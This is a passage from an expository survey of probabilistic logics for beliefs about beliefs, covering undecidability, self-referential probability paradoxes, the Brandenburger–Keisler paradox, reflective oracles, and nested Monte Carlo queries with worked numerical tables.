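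Abadi and Halpern's language includes variables for real numbers and the arithmetic of probabilities, and their proofs depend on multiplying probabilities together. Speranski and Grefenshtein show that the same difficulty remains without any addition or multiplication. If we also remove the variables for real numbers, the problem becomes easier, but the valid sentences still cannot be listed. Comparisons such as "P(Key(x)) = P(Key(y))" under quantifiers are enough. The main idea of their proof has four steps:

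1. Each object x picks out an event, namely the states in which x has the key.
2. A sentence can require that some of these events do not overlap, and that for each of them there is another half as probable and another a third as probable. There must then be infinitely many.
3. The sizes of the events allow further sentences to arrange them in a grid, with a row and a column for every whole number.
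4. Any other event covers some cells of the grid and not others, and so represents a set of pairs of whole numbers. A valid sentence must be true in every model, and hence for every such set.

The grid lets the language define addition and multiplication of whole numbers. None of the steps puts one probability inside another, so the great difficulty of reasoning here comes from quantifying over objects, not from beliefs about beliefs.

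Restricted languages avoid some of the difficulty. If the language has only proportions and properties, with no relations or equality sign, a program can decide which sentences are valid. Halpern gives axioms that are complete when the number of objects has a fixed limit. For one agent's degrees of belief, a program can list the valid sentences if no probability statement contains more than one variable bound by a quantifier outside it. "There is someone who Ann believes has the key" meets this condition, but "there are two people such that Ann believes one trusts the other" does not.

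Tomović and colleagues keep the full language and allow infinitely long proofs instead. Each sentence is finite, but some rules need infinitely many premises. One, like Zhou's, concludes that a probability is at least r from the premises that it is at least s, for every s below r. Another derives common knowledge of φ from the premises that everyone knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. These rules give the logic strong completeness, which finite systems lack, so every consistent set of sentences, even an infinite one, is true in some state of some model. But nobody can write out a proof that uses such a rule in full, so a reasoner would have to establish all the premises at once by a general argument outside the logic.

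### Three systems for reasoning in practice

Hutter and colleagues assign probabilities to sentences from outside the logic. They ask what probability a new sentence should have when an agent already has probabilities for others, such as 1/2 for a coin landing heads and nearly 1 for "all electrons have the same charge". Many answers usually fit the given probabilities, so they propose choosing the consistent distribution that differs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

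Laskey (2006), in *First-Order Bayesian Logic*, starts from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. An ordinary network has a fixed list of quantities, but Laskey uses network fragments with variables in them, and a program copies a fragment for each object it needs. For example, a fragment might describe how a person's expectation of rain depends on whether she has read the forecast, and the program would copy it for Bob, Carol and everyone else. A suitable collection of fragments gives positive probability to every first-order sentence that could be true.

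This generality means that no program can calculate all these probabilities to any desired accuracy. Such a program could recognise every consistent sentence by calculating more and more precisely until the probability was clearly above zero. Another program can recognise every inconsistent sentence by searching for a proof of a contradiction. Running both together would decide whether any given first-order sentence is consistent, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Laskey's algorithm finds any inconsistency in finitely many steps, but for some questions about consistent theories it only approaches the right answer in the limit.

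Laskey's logic has no belief operators. Bob's probability for rain can be a number that depends on Bob, like his height, but the modeller must add the conditions that make all such numbers obey the laws of probability. Lloyd and Ng, in *Probabilistic and Logical Beliefs*, include belief operators and put the probabilities inside the sentences. In their higher-order logic, a function can return a whole probability distribution as its value. Their example is a software agent that recommends television programmes to a household. One of its beliefs has the form

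The agent believes that Alice believes that, for every programme x, the distribution of "Alice likes x" is ….

The rest of the sentence lists cases, such as 0.9 for documentaries and 0.75 for films. The agent has similar beliefs about Bob and Cathy. It multiplies the three distributions, as if the three people's tastes were independent, then calculates the expected share of them who would like a programme. If Alice likes a documentary with probability 0.9, Bob with 0.7 and Cathy with 0.2, the group's score is 0.6. Assuming independence does not affect this average, though it would affect the probability that all three like the documentary.

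Lloyd and Ng also model an urn with an unknown number of balls, which Tomović and colleagues could handle only by listing every possible ball in advance. A distribution over whole numbers gives the number of balls, and a second distribution, over sets, gives their colours. However, the operators for "the agent believes" and "Alice believes" do not come in degrees. To say that the agent is 70% sure of Alice's figure for documentaries, we would need a distribution whose possible values are themselves distributions. Alice's figure would then be one of those values rather than the content of an operator for her beliefs.

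### Whether a general answer exists

Chapman wrote that no one had a general answer for formulas that mix probabilities and quantifiers freely. If he meant that such formulas have no definite meaning, he was mistaken. Halpern had combined proportions and degrees of belief in one language more than two decades earlier, and his definitions give a truth value to every sentence of that language in every model. Ann's belief about snarks becomes a degree of belief about a proportion:

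P_Ann(‖Boojum(x) given Snark(x)‖ₓ = 0.4, given that Edward is a snark and a boojum) = 0.8.

The language of Tomović and colleagues does not include proportions, but their definitions also give a truth value to every sentence about several agents' beliefs, including those with quantifiers inside and outside the beliefs.

If he meant that no one has complete rules for reasoning with these formulas, he was right. Abadi and Halpern proved the stronger result that no finite set of rules can be complete. The rules of a probabilistic logic can still be correct and useful without proving every valid sentence. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no finite set of rules is complete for the arithmetic of whole numbers either, and mathematicians still prove a great deal about whole numbers.

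Choosing the degrees of belief remains a matter of judgement. Laplace, Carnap and Hintikka disagreed about how much a hundred black ravens should count, although all three could have used the same language, and the prior of Hutter and colleagues is one choice among many. The same is true of beliefs about other people. If Ann has seen Bob trust the forecast 99 times without exception, her probability that he always will is 0.50 if she gave that generalization a prior of 0.01 and spread the rest evenly over his possible rates of trusting it. Her probability is zero if she began with Laplace's prior and the series of forecasts has no end.

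## Belief statements that refer back to themselves

Applying a belief operator to a sentence φ always produces a longer sentence that contains φ, such as L_Ann(0.5, φ), so no sentence can contain itself or be about its own probability. Self-reference becomes possible once agents can have beliefs about everything that another agent believes.

### Operators and predicates

The sentence "Ann is certain that Bob is unsure of something" is modelled on an example in Campbell-Moore (2016), *Self-Referential Probability*. It means that Ann is certain there is some sentence to which Bob gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Here "some" ranges over sentences, whereas in the previous languages it ranged over objects such as people and keys. With belief operators, we would need an infinitely long "or", with one clause for each sentence that Bob might be unsure of.

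A belief predicate solves this problem. An operator, like "not", attaches to a sentence, whereas a predicate, like "is black", attaches to the name of an object. We number the sentences of the language, use the numbers as their names, and let P_Bob(n) stand for Bob's probability for sentence number n. Ann's belief is then

P_Ann("there is a sentence n such that 0 < P_Bob(n) < 1") = 1,

where the quotation marks stand for the number of the sentence between them.

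If the language also contains arithmetic, it can describe operations on sentences as operations on their numbers. A method that goes back to Gödel then yields sentences about themselves:

1. Let F(x) be the formula "Ann's probability for the sentence we get by putting the number x into formula number x is below 1/2".
2. F has a number too, say 5,000.
3. Putting 5,000 into F gives "Ann's probability for the sentence we get by putting the number 5,000 into formula number 5,000 is below 1/2".
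4. Formula number 5,000 is F, so the sentence that step 3 describes is the sentence in step 3.

Call this sentence π. Arithmetic proves that π is true exactly when Ann's probability for π is below 1/2.

We could prevent this by dividing the language into levels and allowing statements only about the probabilities of sentences at lower levels. Tarski proposed such a hierarchy for truth. Campbell-Moore objects that we have one notion of belief for all sentences, and that the restriction would exclude ordinary remarks. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, remarks during the campaign that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. The remark is partly about itself only if Smith wins, so we couldn't have identified the problem from its grammar.

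### "My probability for this sentence is below one half"

Suppose Ann obeys the laws of probability, gives probability 1 to whatever arithmetic proves, and is certain of her own degrees of belief. Her probability for π is either below 1/2 or not:

- If it is below 1/2, she is certain that it is. She is therefore certain of π, and her probability for π is 1.
- If it is at least 1/2, she is certain of that too. She is therefore certain that π is false, and her probability for π is 0.

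Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot meet all three requirements. Yet with belief operators, the same requirements are compatible, since every Harsanyi type space satisfies them.

Giving up introspection is enough to deal with π on its own. In Samet's two-state model, Ann obeys the laws of probability but is not introspective. She gives rain probability 1/3 in the state where it rains and 2/3 in the state where it is dry. Like π, "It will rain" is therefore true exactly when she gives it a probability below 1/2.

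A belief predicate also creates trouble for a weaker form of introspection, limited to certainty. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) proposes axioms for a probability predicate, with the rule that whatever the axioms prove has probability 1. It then adds the axiom that anyone who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The trouble comes from a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "Ann is not certain of λ".

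1. Suppose Ann is certain of λ. By the new axiom, she is certain that she is certain of λ.
2. It provably follows from her being certain of λ that λ is false, so she is certain that λ is false.
3. She cannot be certain both of λ and of its negation, so she is not certain of λ.
4. This is what λ means, so the axioms have proved λ. Whatever they prove has probability 1, so Ann is certain of λ after all.

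The last step applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on introspection. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, the proof therefore leaves open whether an agent can be introspective about certainty. It shows that she cannot be both introspective about certainty and certain of everything that follows from that introspection.

Everyday situations can have the same structure as π. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Greaves, an insecure boss will promote Alice exactly if she gives her own promotion a probability below 1/2. Egan and Elga argue that a rational Alice should never come to believe this about her boss. The same advice doesn't work for π, because arithmetic proves the corresponding equivalence for π.

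According to Campbell-Moore, the philosopher Michael Caie concludes that the laws of probability are at fault. A common argument for these laws is that an agent who breaks them could choose other degrees of belief that are closer to the truth whatever happens. Caie objects that Ann's degree of belief in a sentence like π affects whether it is true. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from 1 for a true sentence and from 0 for a false one. If Ann gives π probability 1/2, then π is false, so she does best to give "not π" probability 1, and her total inaccuracy is 1/4 + 0 = 1/4. If her two probabilities add up to 1, as the laws require, her total is at least 1/2.

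Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require negative degrees of belief and different degrees of belief for equivalent sentences, and rejects the standard partly for this reason. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational agent should suspend judgement about self-referential belief statements. Bayesian theory has no obvious way to represent suspended judgement, because even a probability of 1/2 is a definite degree of belief.

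### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Two agents can run into a similar contradiction without numbering any sentences. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, show that the following is impossible:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption to be wrong.

Their models have a set of states for Ann and another for Bob, and use possibility in place of probability. In each of her states, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible, and vice versa. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if it is true in those states and no others. An assumption is therefore an agent's strongest belief about the other agent, and her other beliefs about him follow from it. For example, if Ann considers possible exactly those states in which Bob saw a wet forecast, then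 she assumes that he saw a wet forecast. She also believes, but does not assume, that he looked at the forecast.

Bob's assumption about Ann is wrong if he considers her actual state impossible. Let D be the statement that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong, meaning that in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers her actual state impossible. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

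- If D is true of her, take any state of Bob's that she considers possible. By D, he considers her actual state impossible there. But he assumes D there, so he considers possible every state of hers where D is true, including the actual one.
- If D is false of her, she considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her actual state possible. He assumes D there, so he considers possible only states where D is true. D is therefore true of her.

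Both cases are contradictory, so in no state of any model does Ann believe that Bob assumes D.

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one agent is true in some state, the other agent assumes it in some state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language. If a model were complete and D were true in one of Ann's states, Bob would assume D in one of his. "Bob assumes D" would then be true in some state, so Ann would assume it, and therefore believe it, in one of hers. But Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D. If D is true in none of Ann's states, Brandenburger and Keisler show that the model lacks a simpler assumption or belief, for example about the statement "Bob rules out nothing".

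The theorem fails if the agents only have to believe each statement about the other, rather than assume it. We can give both agents infinitely many states and match Ann's states one to one with Bob's, so that in each of her states Ann is certain of the matched state. A separate matching does the same for Bob. If a statement about one agent is true in some state, the other agent then believes it in some state. The theorem also fails if only Ann has to be able to assume every statement, because we can give her one state for each non-empty set of Bob's states, in which she assumes that set.

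Finally, the theorem depends on negation. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes", but without "not". In these models the language can express the negation of D but not D. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why negation matters. Let Q be the negation of D, and let O be any operation that turns one statement into another. If Ann believes that Bob assumes O(Q), and her beliefs are consistent, then Q is true of her exactly when O(Q) is. When O is "not", this is a contradiction. Operations built from "and" and "or" cannot reverse the truth value of every statement, so Q and O(Q) can have the same truth value. Abramsky and Zvesper also extend the paradox to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something.

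The philosopher G. E. Moore noted that it is odd to say "it is raining but I don't believe it". Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares Moore's sentence with "Bob assumes D". An agent with consistent beliefs can believe Moore's sentence if she is not introspective, though only when it is false. But if Ann's beliefs are consistent, she cannot believe "Bob assumes D" even without introspection.

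### Why universal type spaces still exist

The theorem does not rule out a universal type space, which contains every belief hierarchy that arises in any type space. Universal type spaces limit which sets of states an agent needs to have beliefs about. If agents needed beliefs about every set, completeness would be impossible. With four states for Bob, there are 15 non-empty sets of them, so Ann would need at least 15 states. There are 32,767 non-empty sets of those, so Bob would need at least that many, and so on. Using infinitely many states does not help, since Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. In a universal type space, however, agents assign probabilities only to events, and Brandenburger and Keisler attribute the existence of such spaces to restrictions of this kind.

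Sentences with belief operators can express that Bob is certain of D, but not that he assumes it, which also requires that he rule out no state where D is true. The two type spaces that Zhou used for knowledge show this. In the single-state space, Ann rules out nothing. In state w of the other space, she rules out w′ by giving it probability 0. The same belief sentences are true in the single state and in w, so none of them expresses "Ann rules out nothing". A universal type space therefore includes every belief that the operators can describe, but Brandenburger and Keisler's language describes more.

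### Repairs and their costs

One repair for a single agent with a belief predicate keeps the laws of probability for finitely many sentences and makes introspection approximate. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked it out at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of safe AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth. Introspection in this repair covers only open intervals, so if Ann's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, she is certain that it does.

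We can see how this treats π:

1. If Ann gave π less than 1/2, she would be certain of that, and so certain of π. If she gave it more than 1/2, she would be certain that it is false. Her probability for π must therefore be exactly 1/2.
2. She is then certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on.
3. No open interval gives her certainty about which side of 1/2 it is on. She gives probability 1/2 to its being just below, and there is no contradiction.

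If Ann thinks her probability is below 1/2, she must therefore think it is below by less than any positive fraction, although it is actually 1/2. Her beliefs about her own probabilities are accurate up to an infinitesimal error. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment of probabilities to all sentences exists, but does not show how to calculate it.

This repair is incompatible with the Gaifman condition, which makes the probability of "for all n" the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions. Ann is certain, for every whole number n, that her probability for π is above 1/2 − 1/n. By the Gaifman condition, she would be certain that all these bounds hold together. Her probability for π could then not be below 1/2, so she would be certain that π is false. Under the repair, she instead gives probability 1/2 to the bound failing for some n, but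 probability 0 to it failing for any particular n she can name. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, reports a worse case, in which "there is an n with this property" has probability 1, but for any finite list of numbers, the probability that one of them has the property is 0.

Campbell-Moore's own repair drops the requirement that every sentence have a single number as its probability. It adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which we evaluate sentences in stages. At first we evaluate only sentences that do not mention probability or truth. At each later stage, we evaluate a statement about a probability if the earlier stages determine whether it is true. Suppose Ann gives three states probability 1/3 each, and that φ is true in the first, false in the second and still unevaluated in the third. "Ann gives φ at least 0.3" is then true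 and "Ann gives φ at least 0.7" is false, whatever value φ might later receive in the third state. "Ann gives φ at least 0.5" stays unevaluated until φ receives a value there. If φ never does, Ann's probability for it is the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

Evaluating π requires first evaluating π, so the process never settles it in any state, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1. Sentences with belief operators all receive their usual values. To keep introspection, Campbell-Moore restates it with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that Ann gives φ at least r, then she is certain that she does. Only sentences that the process has settled count as true here, so the principle no longer applies to π and the contradiction disappears. The Gaifman condition also still holds in a suitable form if the underlying measures are countably additive.

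But some laws of probability fail in this construction. For example, "π or not π" is a tautology but does not get probability 1. The proof rules are complete only if they include a rule with infinitely many premises, as in the logic of Tomović and colleagues. Campbell-Moore's thesis also studies a variant in which Ann's beliefs form a set of probability functions. Another variant keeps ordinary logic and probabilities, but its interpretations of the language never stop changing, and it is hard to say which is correct.

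### A listener who trusts a speaker

An agent can run into a related difficulty without considering any sentence about itself. The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, imagines a Bayesian listener who hears one statement after another from a speaker. Demski argues that the listener cannot meet four conditions at once:

- **Rich hypotheses.** For any list of statements that a program could produce one by one, the listener gives some probability to the speaker producing that list.
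- **Trust.** Given that the speaker claims X, the listener gives X probability 1.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
- **Computability.** A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of elementary arithmetic, and the listener gave this hypothesis a positive probability at the start. The hypothesis predicts every statement correctly, while its rivals fail sooner or later, so after finitely many statements its probability is above 1/2. The listener now gives each theorem a probability above 1/2 of being claimed eventually, and because she trusts the speaker, she gives the theorem itself more than 1/2. If arithmetic refutes a sentence, its negation is a theorem, so by minimal consistency the sentence has a probability below 1/2. A program that calculated the listener's probabilities could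 therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which logicians have proved no program can do.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because some details are open. For example, the listener may have to give positive probability to one particular order of recitation. The result is striking because its conditions are weak. The listener need not recognise any logical law beyond not believing both X and "not X". The speaker is a simple program whose next statement may be easy to predict, and the difficulty comes from the whole set of statements it will eventually make.

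One commenter attributes the problem to the trust condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A listener could instead trust only what the speaker says within the next 1,000 steps. Demski finds it unsatisfying that such a listener could not even consider that a speaker might be perfectly honest. If the listener gives this possibility some probability, then her probabilities given that the speaker is honest are uncomputable by the same argument.

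Demski would rather give up strict Bayesian updating. The alternative is logical induction, in which a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical sentences behave like market prices and improve over time as the reasoner corrects those that a trader could exploit. These probabilities can be inconsistent at any given moment, so the reasoner loses the consistency that the laws of probability are supposed to guarantee.

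### Agents who predict each other

In Demski's argument, only the listener forms beliefs about the other agent. When both agents do so, each agent's set of hypotheses must include how the other actually behaves, which depends on the other's own hypotheses. Economists call this the grain of truth problem, where the "grain of truth" is the positive probability that each agent must assign to the other's actual strategy.

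*Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of a Bayesian who watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, both false: that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 in favour of 2/3 when there have been ten more heads than tails. In a long series of fair tosses, heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the Bayesian switches between the two hypotheses forever. The same will happen to Ann in a game where Bob chooses between two actions with equal probability, if she considers only 1/3 and 2/3 as the probability of one of them.

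Enlarging the set of hypotheses does not obviously help. Suppose Ann considers every strategy that a program could follow. To choose her best reply, she has to average over all of them, which in general no program can do, so her own strategy is outside the set. If Bob considers the same set, he gives her actual strategy probability zero.

A reflective oracle, introduced by Fallenstein and colleagues, makes the set large enough to include the best replies. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. This one answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", where the program being asked about may also consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

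The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction like the one with π. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. The repair by Christiano and his co-authors also gives π a probability of exactly 1/2.

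If each agent's hypotheses are all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle could follow, then the agent's best reply is also one of those strategies, because averaging over them and choosing a best reply takes only further questions to the oracle. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published this solution in 2016. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to all games with computable rules, including games whose rules the players do not know. When the rules are unknown, the players use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and playing the best strategy for it. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

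*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which may contain several Bayesian agents. The program can consult an oracle about the agents' shared prediction method, which is itself a weighted average of all these hypotheses. The paper proves that such a method exists, so the method gives positive probability to universes that contain agents who use it.

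These solutions give up computability, one of Demski's four conditions. A program that computed a reflective oracle could separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, even though some other programs never stop. This is impossible for the same reason that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences. A program can at most keep revising its answers. For a limit-computable oracle, each answer eventually settles on the correct one, but in general there is no way to tell when it has.

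## Computing with beliefs about beliefs

No program can compute the reflective oracles that let agents predict each other without end. Researchers who build working models therefore stop after a few levels of nesting, and calculate with short lists of states or random samples. They can usually express the nested belief they want, but its value is hard to compute.

### Nested queries

Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, represent each agent as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs. A query runs such a program subject to a condition. The simplest way to carry out a query is rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly until a run meets the condition, then returns that run's result. If the program draws a state from Ann's rain table and the condition is a wet forecast, the query returns a rainy state with probability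 0.8.

Bob's inference is then a query that Ann's program can contain. It is called a nested query because another query runs the program that contains it. As Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) point out, this requires conditioning to be an ordinary operation of the programming language. If we could only condition a finished program from outside, we could not nest queries, just as we cannot put one P inside another in the propositional probability calculus.

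Stuhlmüller and Goodman's first example is a coordination game. Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés, A or B, but they can't contact each other. Each knows the other's preferences. Going by preference alone, Ann would choose A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. Zhang and Amin (2022), in *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, write the game as a short program. Each agent draws a café from their own preferences, runs the other's query to get a simulated choice, and keeps the draw only if the two match. At depth 0, Bob considers only his own preferences.

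| Agent | Simulates | Both at A | Both at B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, depth 0 | nobody | | | 0.450 |
| Ann, depth 1 | Bob, depth 0 | 0.8 × 0.450 = 0.360 | 0.2 × 0.550 = 0.110 | 0.360 / 0.470 = 0.766 |
| Bob, depth 1 | Ann, depth 1 | 0.45 × 0.766 = 0.345 | 0.55 × 0.234 = 0.129 | 0.345 / 0.474 = 0.728 |
| Ann, depth 2 | Bob, depth 1 | 0.8 × 0.728 = 0.582 | 0.2 × 0.272 = 0.054 | 0.582 / 0.636 = 0.915 |
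| Bob, depth 2 | Ann, depth 2 | 0.45 × 0.915 = 0.412 | 0.55 × 0.085 = 0.047 | 0.412 / 0.459 = 0.898 |

Bob slightly prefers B, but at depth 2 he goes to A nine times out of ten because he expects Ann to go there. Zhang and Amin's program starts with Ann at depth 8, where she chooses A with probability 0.9999.

The limit on depth is a modelling choice, and it can reverse a conclusion. In an example from the online textbook chapter *Inference about inference*, a teacher holds one of two three-sided dice and shows the learner one face to tell her which die it is. Die A lands red, green and blue with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and die B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The teacher shows green. A learner at depth 0 assumes that the teacher simply rolled the die, so she gives B a probability of 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. At depth 1 she assumes that the teacher chose the face to help her. A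 teacher with die B could have shown red, which die A never produces, so the learner's probability for B falls to about 0.4. Without a depth limit, the program would simulate the teacher and learner reasoning about each other forever.

Zhang and Amin proved that the café game doesn't need nested queries. We can draw every choice independently and keep only the runs in which all the choices agree. For Bob at depth 2, this means three draws from his preferences and two from Ann's. All five are A with probability 0.45³ × 0.8² = 0.0583 and all are B with probability 0.55³ × 0.2² = 0.0067, so A again has a probability of about 0.90 among the runs we keep. This works because no simulated agent uses anything that the simulating agent has already drawn.

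Usually the simulated agent does use such information. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that Bob saw a wet forecast or a dry one, and Bob thought beforehand that a wet forecast had probability 0.2. Ann's program draws the forecast Bob saw, then simulates his reasoning with a query that draws states until one matches that forecast. If we remove the query and discard runs that don't match, we discard 80% of the runs where he saw a wet forecast and only 20% of the others. Ann's probability that he saw a wet forecast would then fall from 0.5 to 0.2, although she has learned nothing. With the query it stays at 0.5, because conditioning inside a query affects only that query's result. Zhang and Amin precisely define this behaviour for programs that call themselves, and prove that every program in their language has a well-defined meaning.

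The café program returns a choice and never outputs Bob's probability. Some languages have notation closer to belief operators. In the one that the *memo tutorial sidebar* describes, the programmer writes "thinks" after an agent's name and then lists other agents' choices in brackets. But a sentence such as L_Ann(0.4, L_Bob(0.7, R)) compares Bob's probability with a threshold, so a program that works by sampling must first estimate that probability.

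### Estimates inside estimates

One agent's probability is easy to estimate. If Ann draws 10,000 states from her table, the proportion that are rainy will typically differ from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.005, and she can make the estimate as accurate as she likes by drawing more.

Estimating her probability for a statement about Bob takes two stages. In the eight-state table, where Ann is unsure whether Bob looked at the forecast, he gives rain 0.8 with probability 0.3, 0.5 with probability 0.4, and 0.2 with probability 0.3. To estimate how probable Ann thinks it is that Bob gives rain at least 0.7, we draw a state from her measure, then draw m states from the measure Bob has there. We count Bob as giving rain at least 0.7 if at least 70% of his m states are rainy. Then we repeat this for many states of Ann's and take the proportion that we counted. As the number of Ann's states grows,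 with m fixed, the estimates settle on these values:

| Draws from Bob's measure (m) | "Bob gives rain at least 0.7" | "Bob gives rain at least 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 0.298 | 0.5 |
| True value | 0.300 | 0.7 |

With one draw, Bob's sample is either entirely rainy or entirely dry, so the method only measures how often it rains. With three draws, all three must be rainy, and the result is 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.5³ + 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.206. Increasing m corrects the error, while drawing more of Ann's states only makes the wrong answer vary less.

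Increasing m doesn't help when the threshold is 0.5. If Bob hasn't looked, he gives rain exactly 0.5, so his sample falls short of the threshold about half the time, however large m is. The estimate therefore loses about half of the 0.4 that Ann gives to this case. Sampling until the answer is clear doesn't solve this either, because when Bob's probability is exactly 0.5, the margin of error normally keeps including 0.5. If we ask about "at least 0.49" instead, the true value is still 0.7, and the estimate approaches it as m grows.

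Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analysed this kind of calculation in general. A Monte Carlo estimate is an average over random draws. If the outer calculation only averages the inner estimates, as it would to find the average of Bob's probability, the inner errors cancel and one inner draw for each outer draw is enough. The errors generally don't cancel if the outer calculation applies a threshold, a logarithm or another nonlinear function. Rainforth and colleagues prove this using the squared difference between each inner estimate and its true value. The exact answer is zero, but any imperfect estimate adds a positive amount.

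They prove that the nested estimate converges to the right answer as the numbers of inner and outer draws both grow without limit, provided the function is smooth. Jumps, such as a threshold, are usually harmless if the inner value has probability zero of landing exactly on one. In their example, a clinic treats a cancer patient only if a simulated probability of success is above 0.35, and the estimates converged as the theory predicts. Bob's value is 0.5, exactly at the jump, with probability 0.4, so the theorem doesn't apply.

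Each further level of nesting makes the calculation slower. With D nested levels, if the functions are smooth and the draws are divided optimally among the levels, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(D+2)), where T is the total number of draws. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many draws with no nesting, 1,000 times with one nested level and 10,000 times with two.

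These results exposed a fault in existing software. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, tested Anglican, a programming language that offers nested queries. For each inner query, Anglican in effect drew two candidates and kept one, however long the whole program ran. On a simple model, its output differed substantially from a reference calculation that used five million outer draws and a thousand inner draws for each. The output was close to what one would get by ignoring the inner query's evidence. In a model where Ann reasons about Bob, the Bob she simulates would barely take his evidence into account.

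Rainforth's remedy is to increase the number of inner draws as the program runs, for example to about √n on the nth outer run. Earlier runs then don't need to be revised. With the recommended settings, the systematic error is at most about twice that of the usual nested method for the same total number of draws, and the random error is smaller. The corrected output was indistinguishable from the reference. The method still has a systematic error after any finite number of draws, and *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) argues that no general-purpose scheme for nested queries can avoid this error.

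We can do better in two special cases. If the inner agent can be in only a few situations, we can estimate each one separately with as many draws as we like. Bob has three types, so we need only three long simulations of him, not a new one for each of Ann's states. If the outer calculation squares Bob's probability, we can make two independent draws and record whether both are rainy. The average is correct because the probability that both are rainy is the square of Bob's probability.

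Exact inner draws also solve the problem when the outer program needs only one draw at a time. In the café game, Ann's program uses only one simulated choice per run, and rejection sampling can draw that choice exactly. However, each rejection at one depth means repeating all the simulation below it. One choice by Bob at depth 2 takes about 15 runs of Bob at depth 0 on average, and each additional level of depth multiplies this number by nearly three.

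### How people judge sentences about a player's beliefs

In the café game the modeller decides what the agents believe, but people usually have to infer others' beliefs from their actions. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how people judge sentences about such beliefs.

In their task, people watch a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems. Doors block some of the gems, and the keys are hidden in boxes. The viewer doesn't know which gem the player wants or where the player thinks the keys are. First, 42 people watched such scenes and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key". After exclusions, 241 sentences about current beliefs and 228 about initial beliefs remained. Another 94 people then rated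 how likely the sentences about current beliefs were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 104 others rated those about initial beliefs. Ying and colleagues excluded 12 of these raters for guessing the player's goal poorly. They used 20 scenes, with five sentences of each kind per scene.

The formal language starts with a first-order language for keys and boxes, and adds belief words that it defines by thresholds on the player's probability:

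| Phrase | Player's probability for the content |
|---|---|
| believes that it might be | at least 0.20 |
| believes that it is likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes | at least 0.75 |
| is certain, or believes that it must be | at least 0.95 |

"Knows" means that the player believes something and it is true. The language also has comparisons, such as "thinks a key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2", and quantifiers. For example, "is certain what colour the key is" means that there is some colour the player is certain the key has. A language model translates the English sentences into this language. In a test on 125 sentences, 91% of the translations were right or equivalent. When the same model translated straight into inequalities between probabilities, only 42% were, although the inequalities can express exactly the same things.

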